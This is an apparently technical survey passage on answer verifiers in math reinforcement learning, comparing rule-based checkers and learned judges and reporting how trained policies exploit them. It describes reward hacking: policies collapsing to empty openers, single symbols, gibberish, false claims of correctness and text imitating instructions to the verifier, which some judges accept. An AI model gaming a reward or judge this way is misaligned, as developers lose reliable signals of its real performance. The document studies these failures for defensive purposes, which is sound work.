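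Of the 95,000 problems with at least one rejected response, 40,000 had a correct response among the rejections. The false negatives were unevenly distributed. In CN_K12, the collection's Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejected responses were correct. The checker would therefore withhold deserved rewards more often on a training set with many such problems than on the collection as a whole.

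To find the causes, Xu and colleagues defined seven broad types of error with 31 subtypes and used Grok-3-mini to classify the errors. In the largest group, the reference answer or the policy's answer contained natural language. Formatting differences came second, including missing spaces and different delimiters. Notation differences came third, such as an interval in place of an inequality, a kind of mismatch that Math-Verify sometimes rejects deliberately. The errors were so varied that fixing any one type would leave many others.

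### An audit that blames full stops

Xin reached a different conclusion about the causes in *Where the Verifier Fails* (September 2026). Xin took 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them invented for the study, and mechanically rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, inserting a line break, or replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`. If a checker rejects the rewritten version of a reference answer, that is a false negative, and no judge is needed to confirm it.

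The audit covered four checkers: a string normaliser descended from DeepSeekMath's code, a reference checker that compares strings, then numbers, then SymPy expressions, and Math-Verify in two configurations. It produced 307,420 verdicts, including some on rewrites that change the meaning, which tested for false positives, and some on rewrites where checkers may reasonably differ, such as adding a unit. The acceptance rates are based on about 114,000 verdicts.

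Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it claims to handle. For example, the string normaliser was not penalised for rejecting every rewritten set. The range of 53.8% to 95.2% therefore comes from different inputs, although Xin presents them as the same. The last column of the table adds the excluded rewrites back, using the rejection rates Xin reports for them.

| Checker | Rewrites scored | Accepted | Accepted out of all 31,266 |
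|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | about 87% |
| Strings, numbers, then SymPy | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX only | 31,266 | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 22,953 | 53.8% | about 42% |

The checker that uses SymPy crashed or failed to interpret the input on 12.7% of the rewritten answers, and it rejected none of the others. In training, these failures may have the same effect as rejections, since a checker that returns no result usually gives no reward. Developers still need to distinguish them, because a failure to read an expression and a faulty comparison need different fixes.

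Xin found that spaces and punctuation, rather than difficult mathematics, caused most of the failures. They accounted for 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures in the LaTeX configuration and 74.1% in the plain one. Xin concluded that much of the problem would be easy to fix.

These percentages depend heavily on the mix of rewrites in the test. Half of the 31,266 rewrites (15,704) altered spaces or punctuation, while only 634 rewrote sets. Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2% of the first kind and 37.5% of the second, but sets contributed just 3.8% of the failures because Xin tested so few of them. Xin acknowledges that real policies do not produce the different kinds of rewrite at equal rates.

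Xu and colleagues, by contrast, counted errors in answers that a policy had written, and words were the most common cause. Mechanical rewrites that preserve meaning contain few such cases. Xin did test answers that began with "The answer is", but treated rejections of them as a difference in specification and left them out of the main rates. Xu and colleagues also kept only boxed answers. When a boxed answer ends a sentence, the full stop normally comes after the box, and the checker discards it during extraction. The punctuation that caused most failures in Xin's audit would therefore seldom reach the comparison.

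Another possible reason is how the audit passed its answers to Math-Verify. The library looks for LaTeX only between delimiters such as dollar signs, or inside a box, and Hugging Face warns that a bare `x = 1` "will not extract anything". Xin prints the test answers without delimiters and does not say whether the audit added them. It probably did in most cases, because the LaTeX configuration could hardly have accepted 79.9% of the rewrites if it had found no LaTeX in them. But the position of the delimiters also matters, because a full stop inside them is read as part of the formula rather than as punctuation. Some of the failures that Xin attributes to the library may therefore come from how the test was set up.

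The two configurations are also unusual. Xin calls LaTeX extraction the library's default, but Hugging Face says the default looks for both LaTeX and plain expressions. Hugging Face recommends using both for a policy's answers unless the developer controls their format, and suggests plain expressions alone for reference answers that are simple numbers. The lowest acceptance rate, 53.8%, comes from a setting that few developers would have reason to use on LaTeX answers.

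Configuration mistakes do happen, and they can have a large effect. In the audit, the two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers. CAMEL-AI's component can add the missing delimiters automatically, but this option is off by default. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment* sets Math-Verify to look only for LaTeX in the reference answer but for both formats in the policy's response, so a reference without delimiters has to be wrapped before the comparison can work. In Xin's tests, the LaTeX configuration accepted only 75.1% of boxed answers. Developers can find such problems before training by submitting every reference answer as the policy's answer, in the required format, and checking that it passes.

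### Wrong answers that rules accept

Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers from an ordinary policy. In Huang and colleagues' test, Math-Verify's precision ranged from 0.988 on Skywork-OR1 to 0.999 on MATH, so between 1 and 12 of every 1,000 answers it accepted were wrong according to GPT-4o. The other two checkers' precision rounded to 1. These figures don't show whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

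Xin found one that does. The checker that compares strings, numbers and SymPy expressions has a relative tolerance of 0.0001, so it accepts a number a in place of the reference r if

|a − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|

For a reference answer of 10,000, the permitted difference is 1, so the checker accepts 10,001. Xin tested 1,287 integer answers that were off by one. The checker rejected all 1,081 with a reference below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a reference of 10,000 or more. The overall false-positive rate of 16.0% therefore depends on the share of reference answers in the test that were 10,000 or more. None of the other three checkers accepted any off-by-one answers.

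The permitted error grows with the reference answer. If the reference is 2¹⁹, or 524,288, the checker accepts any integer within 52 of it. Counting problems often have large integer answers, so a policy that miscounts by a few would still get the reward. Grading code in the Qwen-Math family uses the same tolerance. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, which are too small for the tolerance to admit a wrong integer. Xin ran no training experiments, so it is unknown whether a policy would learn to approximate large answers instead of calculating them exactly.

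A smaller tolerance brings back false negatives. HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, the documentation of another checker, gives a default relative tolerance of one part in a billion, so 10,001 no longer matches 10,000. But if the reference is 1/3 and the policy writes 0.33333, the answer fails that checker's numerical test, while a tolerance of 0.0001 would accept it. Requiring exact equality for integers and allowing rounding only for decimals would avoid much of this conflict between false positives and false negatives.

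Rule-based checkers can also fail because of programming errors. The evaluation script with the special rule for 0.5 has a fallback for when the normal comparison crashes. The fallback should compare the two answers again without normalising them, but the code compares the first answer with itself. Unless this second comparison also crashes, it will normally report a match whatever the other answer was. The script was written for evaluation, where a few accidental passes inflate a score only slightly, but a policy trained against such a checker could earn rewards with answers that reliably cause a crash.

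Fuzzing, a method from software testing, looks for such faults by feeding a program large numbers of deliberately awkward inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied it to reward checkers, using simple arithmetic problems and completions generated from templates, including some with contradictory answers or slightly wrong numbers. Its most striking result, a false-positive rate of 83%, came from a checker that Ray made faulty on purpose, which accepted any response whose first number was correct.

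That checker initially accepted 100 of 120 wrong completions. Requiring an explicit marker for the final answer reduced this to 28. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no further difference, but tightening the numerical tolerance eliminated the remaining 28.

Ray also ran Math-Verify on 100 of the generated completions. It accepted all 40 correct ones and 10 of the 60 that Ray had labelled wrong. Each of those ten contained the reference value but did not mark it as the final answer. Whether these are false positives depends on what the developer wants to reward. Math-Verify is designed to find answers in any format, and Ray describes the result as a mismatch between that design and a stricter requirement. The stricter requirement is safer for training, since a policy that can earn rewards by mentioning a number is less likely to learn to commit to an answer. A SymPy-based checker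 that required a marked final answer rejected all 60 wrong completions and accepted all 40 correct ones, though simple arithmetic is an easy test of whether strict rules reject too many correct answers.

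## How does a learned verifier judge an answer, and how accurate is it?

A learned verifier does not need a rule for every notation, so it can accept many correct answers that a rule-based checker rejects. On ordinary training problems, the most accurate learned verifier that Huang and colleagues tested accepted about 97% of correct answers, compared with 93% for Math-Verify. About 1% of the answers the learned verifier accepted were wrong. Learned verifiers do much worse on sets of difficult cases. In some tests, the verdicts treated as correct came from another model.

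### What the verifier reads

Huang and colleagues used their shortest prompt for general-purpose models, to discourage them from overthinking. They gave the verifier only the reference answer and the answer extracted from the policy's response, with instructions to write a 1 in a box if the two were mathematically equivalent, and a 0 if they were not or if the extracted answer was nonsense. For models already trained as verifiers, they added the original problem and asked for a step-by-step comparison.

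The correct verdict can depend on the problem as well as the two answers being compared. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies more than 30 patterns of error in learned verifiers, one of which concerns problems that ask for a simplification. If a problem asks for the simplest form of (x² − 1)/(x − 1) and the policy copies the fraction unchanged, its answer equals the reference, x + 1, wherever the fraction is defined. A verifier that compares only the two answers could therefore reasonably accept it, while one that also has the problem can detect that the policy did not simplify the fraction.

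CompassVerifier, the family of models that Liu and colleagues trained, reads the problem, the reference answer and the policy's whole response. Reading the whole response avoids the mistakes of a separate extraction program and lets the verifier detect a response that stops midway or repeats itself, but it also gives the policy much more text with which to influence the verdict.

### Direct verdicts and written reasoning

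xVerify, a family of verifiers with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, is discriminative, so it outputs a verdict and no reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter general-verifier, from a project called General-Reasoner, is generative. A program has to find a generative verifier's verdict in the text it writes, usually by looking for the boxed 1 or 0, much as a rule-based checker looks for the policy's final answer.

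Huang and colleagues print the reasoning of a small generative verifier that compared 45° with π/4. The verifier was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for the task. It multiplied 45 by π/180 and got π/4. In its explanation, it then converted π/4 back to 45° by multiplying by 180°/π. It concluded that the two answers were the same angle and gave a boxed 1 as its verdict.

Written reasoning can also lead a small model to reject correct answers that are easy to judge. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B judged every response by itself, it accepted only 76% of correct answers on average, far fewer than Math-Verify. Huang and colleagues attribute such results to small models overthinking straightforward cases. When Math-Verify ran first and the model judged only the answers it rejected, the two together accepted 96% of correct answers.

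### What a verdict costs

The compute needed for verification depends on the size of the verifier, the number of responses, and how much text the verifier processes and generates. In each training step, Huang and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, for a total of 8,192 responses of up to 8,192 tokens each. A discriminative verifier that receives only the extracted answer processes a short prompt and generates very little text. A generative verifier may produce several paragraphs per response, and a verifier that receives whole responses may process thousands of extra tokens for each verdict.

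Even a hybrid verifier, whose learned part judges fewer responses, can add many hours to training. The researchers' hybrid increased training time by 25.7% compared with Math-Verify alone. Their runs took about three days on 32 Nvidia H100 processors. If a run with Math-Verify alone took that long, the hybrid would add about 18 hours.

Gupta and Joshi report a smaller overhead for TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that Xu and colleagues developed to catch false negatives. It added 6% to the time per step. The two training systems differ, so these figures do not show which verifier is more efficient.

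Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, reduced the work further by sending TinyV only a random tenth of the rule-based checker's rejections. In one training run, TinyV judged 7,963 responses, about 8% of the total. This sample is enough to estimate how often the checker is wrong, but most of the correct answers that the checker rejects are never rechecked.

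### How developers train verifiers

Developers often train a small verifier to imitate a larger model, a method called distillation. According to Liu and colleagues, xVerify learned from GPT-4o, and general-verifier also learned from a larger model. Distillation saves the expense of human labels, but the small verifier can learn the larger model's mistakes.

Huang and colleagues trained their own generative verifier by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on those of its judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. They took 1,000 problems from the DeepScaleR training set, had a 32-billion-parameter model write eight responses to each, and asked both GPT-4o and the smaller model whether each response matched the reference. After removing duplicates and disagreements, they had about 20,000 judgments for training. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's average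 precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

Liu and colleagues used several models and human annotators to label the data for CompassVerifier. They started with more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and general reasoning. Three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes judged each response, and Math-Verify also judged responses from several math datasets. The researchers removed responses on which all the judges agreed, which they considered too easy to be useful.

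DeepSeek-V3 then judged the remaining responses several times with different prompts. If its verdicts agreed, the response went into the training data with that verdict as its label. Human annotators labelled the responses on which its verdicts differed, and most of the valuable ones went into a test set called VerifierBench.

The researchers also created training examples for known weaknesses. To teach the verifier about notation, they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each reference answer in one to three equivalent forms, and checked every rewrite with a symbolic algebra program. For recurring mistakes, experts reviewed 5,000 labelled examples and recorded why judgments had gone wrong. The researchers grouped these reasons into more than 20 categories and generated new examples for each. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on VerifierBench rose from 84.0% to 86.7% with the notation examples,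 to 86.4% with the examples of recurring mistakes, and to 87.5% with both.

### The same verifier on easy and hard answers

Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of learned verifiers on all the responses from their strongest policy, and separately on the responses that Math-Verify had not accepted. The table gives averages over their four math problem sets.

| Verifier | Precision, all responses | Recall, all responses | Precision, responses Math-Verify rejected | Recall, responses Math-Verify rejected |
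|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 0.99 | 0.93 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| general-verifier | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The figures for rejected responses look much worse because they exclude the easy correct answers. Suppose 740 of 1,000 responses are correct, roughly the share the researchers' figures imply. Math-Verify accepts 688 of the correct ones, leaving 52 correct responses among about 310 rejections. If a learned verifier then accepts 45 of those 52 and 5 wrong answers, its precision on the rejected responses is 45/50, or 0.90, and its recall is 45/52, or 0.87.

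If the same verifier also accepts the 688 easy answers, its precision on all responses is 733/738 and its recall is 733/740, both about 0.99. Both calculations include the same 5 false positives and 7 false negatives. The false-positive rate is low even on the hard responses, where the verifier accepted only about 2% of the wrong answers.

The figures for rejected responses are more useful for choosing the learned part of a hybrid verifier, because those are the responses it will judge. However, they do not isolate the benefit of training, because general-verifier and xVerify received the original problem, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B received only the two answers. The prompt may explain part of the difference.

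### A false-positive rate of one third

A test by Cai and colleagues gave a much less favourable result. Gupta and Joshi quote their error rates on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Verifier | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 10.4% | 0% |
| LLM verifier | 16.2% | 33.6% |

The LLM verifier was more likely both to accept wrong answers and to reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi do not name the model, but Cai and colleagues used TinyV as the LLM verifier in their training experiments, so these error rates may be TinyV's.

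The verifier's input may explain much of the difference from Huang and colleagues' results. Cai and colleagues write that, in training, their LLM verifier received the problem and the policy's solution, and they do not mention a reference answer. If they ran the MATH-500 test the same way, the 33.6% describes a judge without a reference answer, not a learned verifier.

TinyV overturned 22.9% of the rejections it received in the training run, but this does not by itself show that the rule-based checker had rejected many correct answers. A model that accepts a third of wrong answers would overturn at least 22.9% of rejections even if the checker had made no mistakes.

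Learned judges can also err by rejecting too many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which AceMath-7B-RM, a neural reward model for math, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong responses in that test were artificially corrupted, so they may have been easier to recognize than a policy's own mistakes.

### Benchmarks of disputed answers

VerifierBench consists largely of responses on which models disagreed, so scores on it are low. Liu and colleagues asked each model for a direct verdict. They also tested most of the models on the hard subset of Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench.

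| Verifier | Accuracy on VerifierBench, math only | Accuracy on VerifyBench, hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.9% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4% | 81.8% |
| xVerify-8B | 64.3% | 83.2% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 79.4% | 88.1% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 84.1% | 89.7% |

About 60% of VerifierBench responses across all subjects are incorrect, so a program that rejected every response would score about 60%. If the math part has a similar balance, GPT-4o did little better than that on math. Math was also the hardest of the four subjects for CompassVerifier.

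CompassVerifier had an advantage on VerifierBench because its training data came from the same process as the test. Across all subjects, the 7-billion-parameter version led xVerify-8B by 6.7 percentage points on VerifierBench and by 4.9 on the hard subset of VerifyBench, so most of the lead carried over to a test its creators did not build. Accuracy also depended on the prompt. With the prompt supplied by VerifyBench, CompassVerifier still scored above 86%, but xVerify failed to follow the instructions at all. Changing a specialized verifier's prompt may therefore reduce its accuracy below what its creators reported.

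Gupta and Joshi also summarize results from two benchmarks, both called VerifyBench. General-purpose models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items in the benchmark by Yan and colleagues, while the best systems lost 8. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used the other benchmark to compare verifiers across several academic domains. They found that specialized verifiers were more accurate than general-purpose models but failed to recognize some valid variants of the reference answer.

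*Reasoning over mathematical objects* compared Math-Verify with 13 model-based verifiers on Principia VerifyBench, a set of 168 examples whose answers are structured objects such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. People judged whether each answer was equivalent to the reference. The researchers included only cases in which Math-Verify and o3 disagreed. Since o3 was right on 158 of them (94.05%), Math-Verify could have been right on only the other 10.

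This selection also makes the model-based verifiers' scores hard to interpret. A program that reversed Math-Verify's verdict would get 158 right, two fewer than GPT-OSS-120B. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that a strong model is usually right when it disagrees with Math-Verify about such answers. It cannot be used to estimate how often the two make the same mistake, because it leaves out every case where they agreed.

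The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Current models would probably judge the same examples more accurately, but stronger policies may also write answers that are harder to judge.

### What the labels rest on

A verifier's measured accuracy depends on the labels it is checked against. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, those labels came from GPT-4o, which xVerify had also learned from. If xVerify has learned to accept a kind of answer that GPT-4o wrongly accepts, the tests count that mistake as a correct verdict.

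This concern is smaller for ordinary responses, on which GPT-4o nearly always agreed with Huang and colleagues' human annotators. GPT-4o's score of 63.9% on VerifierBench is consistent with that agreement because VerifierBench leaves out the easy cases and GPT-4o had to give a direct verdict on a whole response. In Huang and colleagues' test, it compared an extracted answer with the reference and explained its reasoning before giving a verdict. But GPT-4o's labels are probably least reliable on difficult answers, which are also the ones on which verifiers differ most. Small differences between verifiers on the responses that Math-Verify rejected may therefore reflect labeling mistakes.

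Models can make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine frontier models were so correlated that their combined judgment was worth about two independent votes. Liu and colleagues removed responses on which three models from the same family agreed. If all three made the same mistake and Math-Verify did not contradict them, no human annotator saw the response and it was left out of VerifierBench.

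Even with perfect labels, a test measures accuracy only on the responses it contains. Suppose a verifier accepts every response of some strange form, and an ordinary policy writes one such response in 10,000. A test of 2,000 responses would probably contain none, so the verifier could still get a nearly perfect score. If training made that form common, the same verifier would accept a large share of wrong answers. Some learned verifiers do accept answers that contain only a symbol or meaningless text.

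About 7% of the examples in VerifierBench are labeled "invalid", which includes responses that stop midway, repeat themselves or refuse to answer. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were substantially worse at identifying these than at identifying ordinary correct and incorrect answers, and Liu and colleagues warn that such responses are especially prone to reward hacking. However, the examples came from models answering benchmark questions, not from policies trained against the verifier under test.

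Like an offline process reward model, a verifier may become less accurate as the policy changes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. That verifier had no reference answer, and nobody has shown that a verifier with one loses accuracy as sharply.

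## How do policies exploit learned verifiers and reward models?

A verifier can judge ordinary answers well and still accept responses that contain no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Alibaba's general-purpose model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with human annotators on 500 ordinary responses and found close agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.88). The same model accepted about two-thirds of responses containing only a blank space, a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. A policy that happens to produce such a response during training can learn to write it instead of solving problems.

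### How an odd response spreads

Exploits first appear by chance. The policy samples its responses at random, so it occasionally stops after an opening phrase, leaves the answer empty or writes a stray symbol. The verifier normally rejects such a response, but if it accepts one, GRPO treats it like any other success. The update makes the policy slightly more likely to produce similar responses, so later batches contain more of them, and each one the verifier accepts raises that probability further.

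A stock phrase that a verifier wrongly accepts can spread through a policy's responses faster than a correct solution. Correct answers usually differ from problem to problem, but the policy can reuse the phrase on all of them, so every acceptance reinforces the same few tokens. The phrase is also short, and the original GRPO formula averages the update over the tokens in a response, so each token in a three-token response gets far more weight than a token in a long solution.

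A policy can gain reward from the phrase even if the verifier accepts it only some of the time. Suppose the verifier accepts it on 30% of problems. A policy that solves 70% of its problems would lose reward by switching to the phrase, so training mostly discourages the switch. A policy that solves only 10% would triple its reward. GRPO increases this risk on hard problems, where a lone false positive gets a large advantage.

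Once nearly every response is the same phrase, the responses to a problem usually get the same verdict, so their advantages are all 0 and GRPO provides little training signal. To recover, the policy would have to write a real solution to a problem on which the verifier rejects the phrase, and by then it rarely writes solutions.

Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled test of this mechanism by Egashira and colleagues, who planted flaws in a checker for arithmetic tasks so that it rewarded responses containing a particular trigger. The damage followed the product of how often the policy produced the trigger at the start and how much extra reward the trigger brought. One trigger word reduced the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a polite opening word as the trigger, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half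 the time, because the extra reward was too small.

Chance also affects whether a policy finds a weakness. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained a policy on MATH ten times against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts, each time with a different random seed, which determines the sampled responses. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that became fixed within about 170 steps. A developer who tried only one of the other five seeds might have concluded that the judge was safe.

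### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao and colleagues began their study after one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from a general instruction dataset that was not limited to mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged each response using the question and the reference answer. They used REINFORCE, an older and simpler method than GRPO, with four responses per question. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy moved unusually far from its starting point.

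The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions from the same dataset. It answered 94.26% of them with the same two-word heading, which introduces a thought process but has nothing after it. Almost all the other responses were one of twelve similar openers. The judge scored about 90% of these responses as correct.

This judge had the reference answer and only had to detect that the response contained no answer to compare with it. The collapse therefore shows that a reference answer does not make a learned verifier safe, though a single run is not enough to estimate how often such collapses happen.

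### How often judges accept empty responses

To find out whether the judge was unusual, Zhao and colleagues tested a range of models on ten responses with no content. Four were a blank space or punctuation, and six were stock openers, some in languages other than English. They paired each response with every question in five test sets, three of them mathematical. No response contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive.

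The table gives the false-positive rates for some of the judges. The first four numeric columns show averages over the ten responses, and the last shows the highest rate for any one response on any one test set.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 1983–2024 | All five test sets | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
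| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| general-verifier | 9.4% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The highest rate matters more for training than the average, since a policy needs to find only one response that the verifier wrongly accepts. General-verifier's average was 9.7%, but it accepted one opener on 87.0% of the AIME problems. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and rates for current models may be quite different.

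A list of forbidden phrases would not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues tried six more phrases that resembled the English openers, and GPT-4o accepted them on 23.4% of MATH problems on average.

The rates for GPT-4o also raise a question about its use as an oracle. If it accepts the same empty responses as the training verifier, the oracle reward will rise along with the training reward and hide the exploitation. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o more safely by giving it extracted answers and letting it write out its reasoning, whereas Zhao and colleagues gave it the whole response and allowed only a YES or NO.

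Larger judges did not reliably have lower false-positive rates in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest rate, but its verdicts barely agreed with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.10). The rate rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

The researchers suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. They had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this. When they removed the question from the prompt, the average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. This fits their explanation, since a model cannot solve a question it has not seen. On NaturalReasoning, a set of general questions, the rate fell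 only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so solving the question cannot be the whole cause.

### Thirteen kinds of degenerate answer

Huang and colleagues started from the outputs of a policy they had trained with a hybrid verifier, whose learned part was a generative verifier they had fine-tuned themselves. The policy learned to exploit the generative verifier, mainly with single symbols and long strings of gibberish.

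They print the verifier's reasoning in both cases. In one, the problem was to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the policy answered with only an opening bracket. The verifier filled in the missing answer from the reference, reading the bracket as the set {0.3}, and produced a long argument that a set containing one number is equivalent to that number. In the other case, it copied the gibberish and then judged it equivalent to a seven-digit number without comparing the two.

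The researchers then tested other verifiers on 471 problems from DeepScaleR. They defined 13 kinds of degenerate answer, including symbols, random characters, text that asserts its own correctness, and text that imitates instructions to the verifier. Each verifier judged one answer of each kind for every problem, or 6,123 answers in all. The table gives the share of these answers accepted by each of several verifiers.

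| Verifier | Single symbols | Gibberish | Claims of correctness with a false justification | Average, 13 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4% | 5.5% | 77.9% | 23.7% |
| Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier | 29.5% | 10.6% | 27.6% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6% | 20.8% | 25.5% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 5.1% | 37.8% | 12.0% |
| general-verifier | 5.9% | 18.1% | 28.5% | 7.7% |
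| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The two xVerify models, the only discriminative verifiers in the test, accepted almost none of the answers, with the smaller one accepting about five of 6,123. Huang and colleagues conclude that generative verifiers, fine-tuned or not, are highly vulnerable. That is true of the small ones and those specialized in mathematics, but several larger general-purpose models accepted less than 3% on average. These larger models were still more vulnerable to some attacks. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 10.0% of answers that imitated a system message.

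Its average of 1.2% is far below the 66.8% that Zhao and colleagues measured for the same model. Different prompts may explain most of the gap. In their accuracy tests, Huang and colleagues used a short prompt that left out the question and told the model to reject nonsense. If they also used it for the probes, their result is consistent with the 0 to 2.8% that Zhao and colleagues found on math problems after removing the question. In that case, a judge's resistance to empty answers would depend as much on its instructions as on its size.

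This also complicates the comparison between Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier and the model they built it from. The average rose from 12.3% to 18.8% after fine-tuning, and the researchers treat this as a sign that fine-tuning made the model more fragile. But their prompt for trained verifiers normally included the question, which may account for part of the increase.

### Why did xVerify resist?

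Huang and colleagues give two reasons for xVerify's robustness. As a discriminative verifier, it does not write out reasoning, which a misleading answer can steer in a generative verifier. They also suggest that training a model only to separate correct answers from incorrect ones teaches it to ignore irrelevant features of the text.

The probes cannot test the two reasons separately, because both discriminative verifiers came from the xVerify family, which differs from the other verifiers in its training data as well as in the form of its verdict. If xVerify's developers trained it on many malformed answers, a generative verifier trained on the same data might have resisted the probes just as well.

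Zhao and colleagues' results weaken the explanation based on written reasoning. Their general-purpose judges accepted empty responses even though every one was told to output only YES or NO. When they instead asked for reasoning and took a majority vote over five attempts, the effect depended on the model. The false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%, while that of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on MATH fell from 85.6% to 42.5%. Written reasoning evidently can make a judge easier to exploit, but judges can also be exploited without it.

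The evidence for the role of training is stronger. Zhao and colleagues also tested a verifier from *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned to give direct verdicts. It accepted 1.1% of the empty responses overall and almost none on the math problems, compared with 12.6% overall for the original model. Both models answered only YES or NO, so the form of the verdict cannot explain the improvement. The verifier improved even though its 160,000 training labels came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge used in the collapsed run.

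Two independently developed verifiers that give direct verdicts rejected most empty responses, while two fine-tuned generative verifiers did not. This makes it less likely that xVerify's result was due to a quirk of one dataset. The effect of the format still can't be separated from that of the training data, because neither study trained the same base model on the same verdicts with and without written reasoning.

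### Reward models with no reference answer

A reward model without a reference answer has to judge whether the mathematics looks right, so a policy can learn to produce text that looks right but isn't. Researchers knew about this weakness before RLVR became common. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how a policy's true performance eventually declines as it is optimized against a learned reward. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found larger reward models delay the decline but don't prevent it. Other early studies found that models scoring whole responses gave higher rewards to longer ones regardless of quality.

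Policies can also exploit process reward models, although these seemed likely to do better because they examine each step. Gupta and Joshi report a case from the work on VeriGate, a training method by Agrawal and colleagues, in which a process reward model's score replaced the check of the final answer. The reward kept rising while performance declined, and in a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. The policy could already solve most of these grade-school problems, so a shortage of genuine rewards does not explain the exploitation.

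Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the 2024 AIME problems, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. One reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the researchers used its score for the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%.

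The year's AIME papers contain only 30 problems, so the accuracy of 3 to 4% is about one problem. A model of this size could hardly have solved many of the 30 under any reward. The run shows that a policy can earn high scores without solving problems, but unlike the fall in the VeriGate case, it does not show that training destroyed an ability the policy had.

Tiwari and colleagues tested what the reward model was responding to by having the trained policy attempt the 2025 AIME problems and then rephrasing its solutions without changing the mathematics. A reward model that judged only the mathematics would give both versions the same scores. The average score was 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 for the trained policy and 0.472 for the trained policy's rephrased solutions. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169, or 43%, of the 0.395 that training had added.

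The researchers attribute the lost 43% to style. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it does not necessarily reflect better mathematics, since elaborate, mistaken reasoning can also keep its score when reworded. The comparison did not include rephrased solutions from the original policy, so it does not show how much rephrasing alone lowers scores. In separate tests on a larger Skywork model, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the score by only 0.02 on average, so this effect is probably small.

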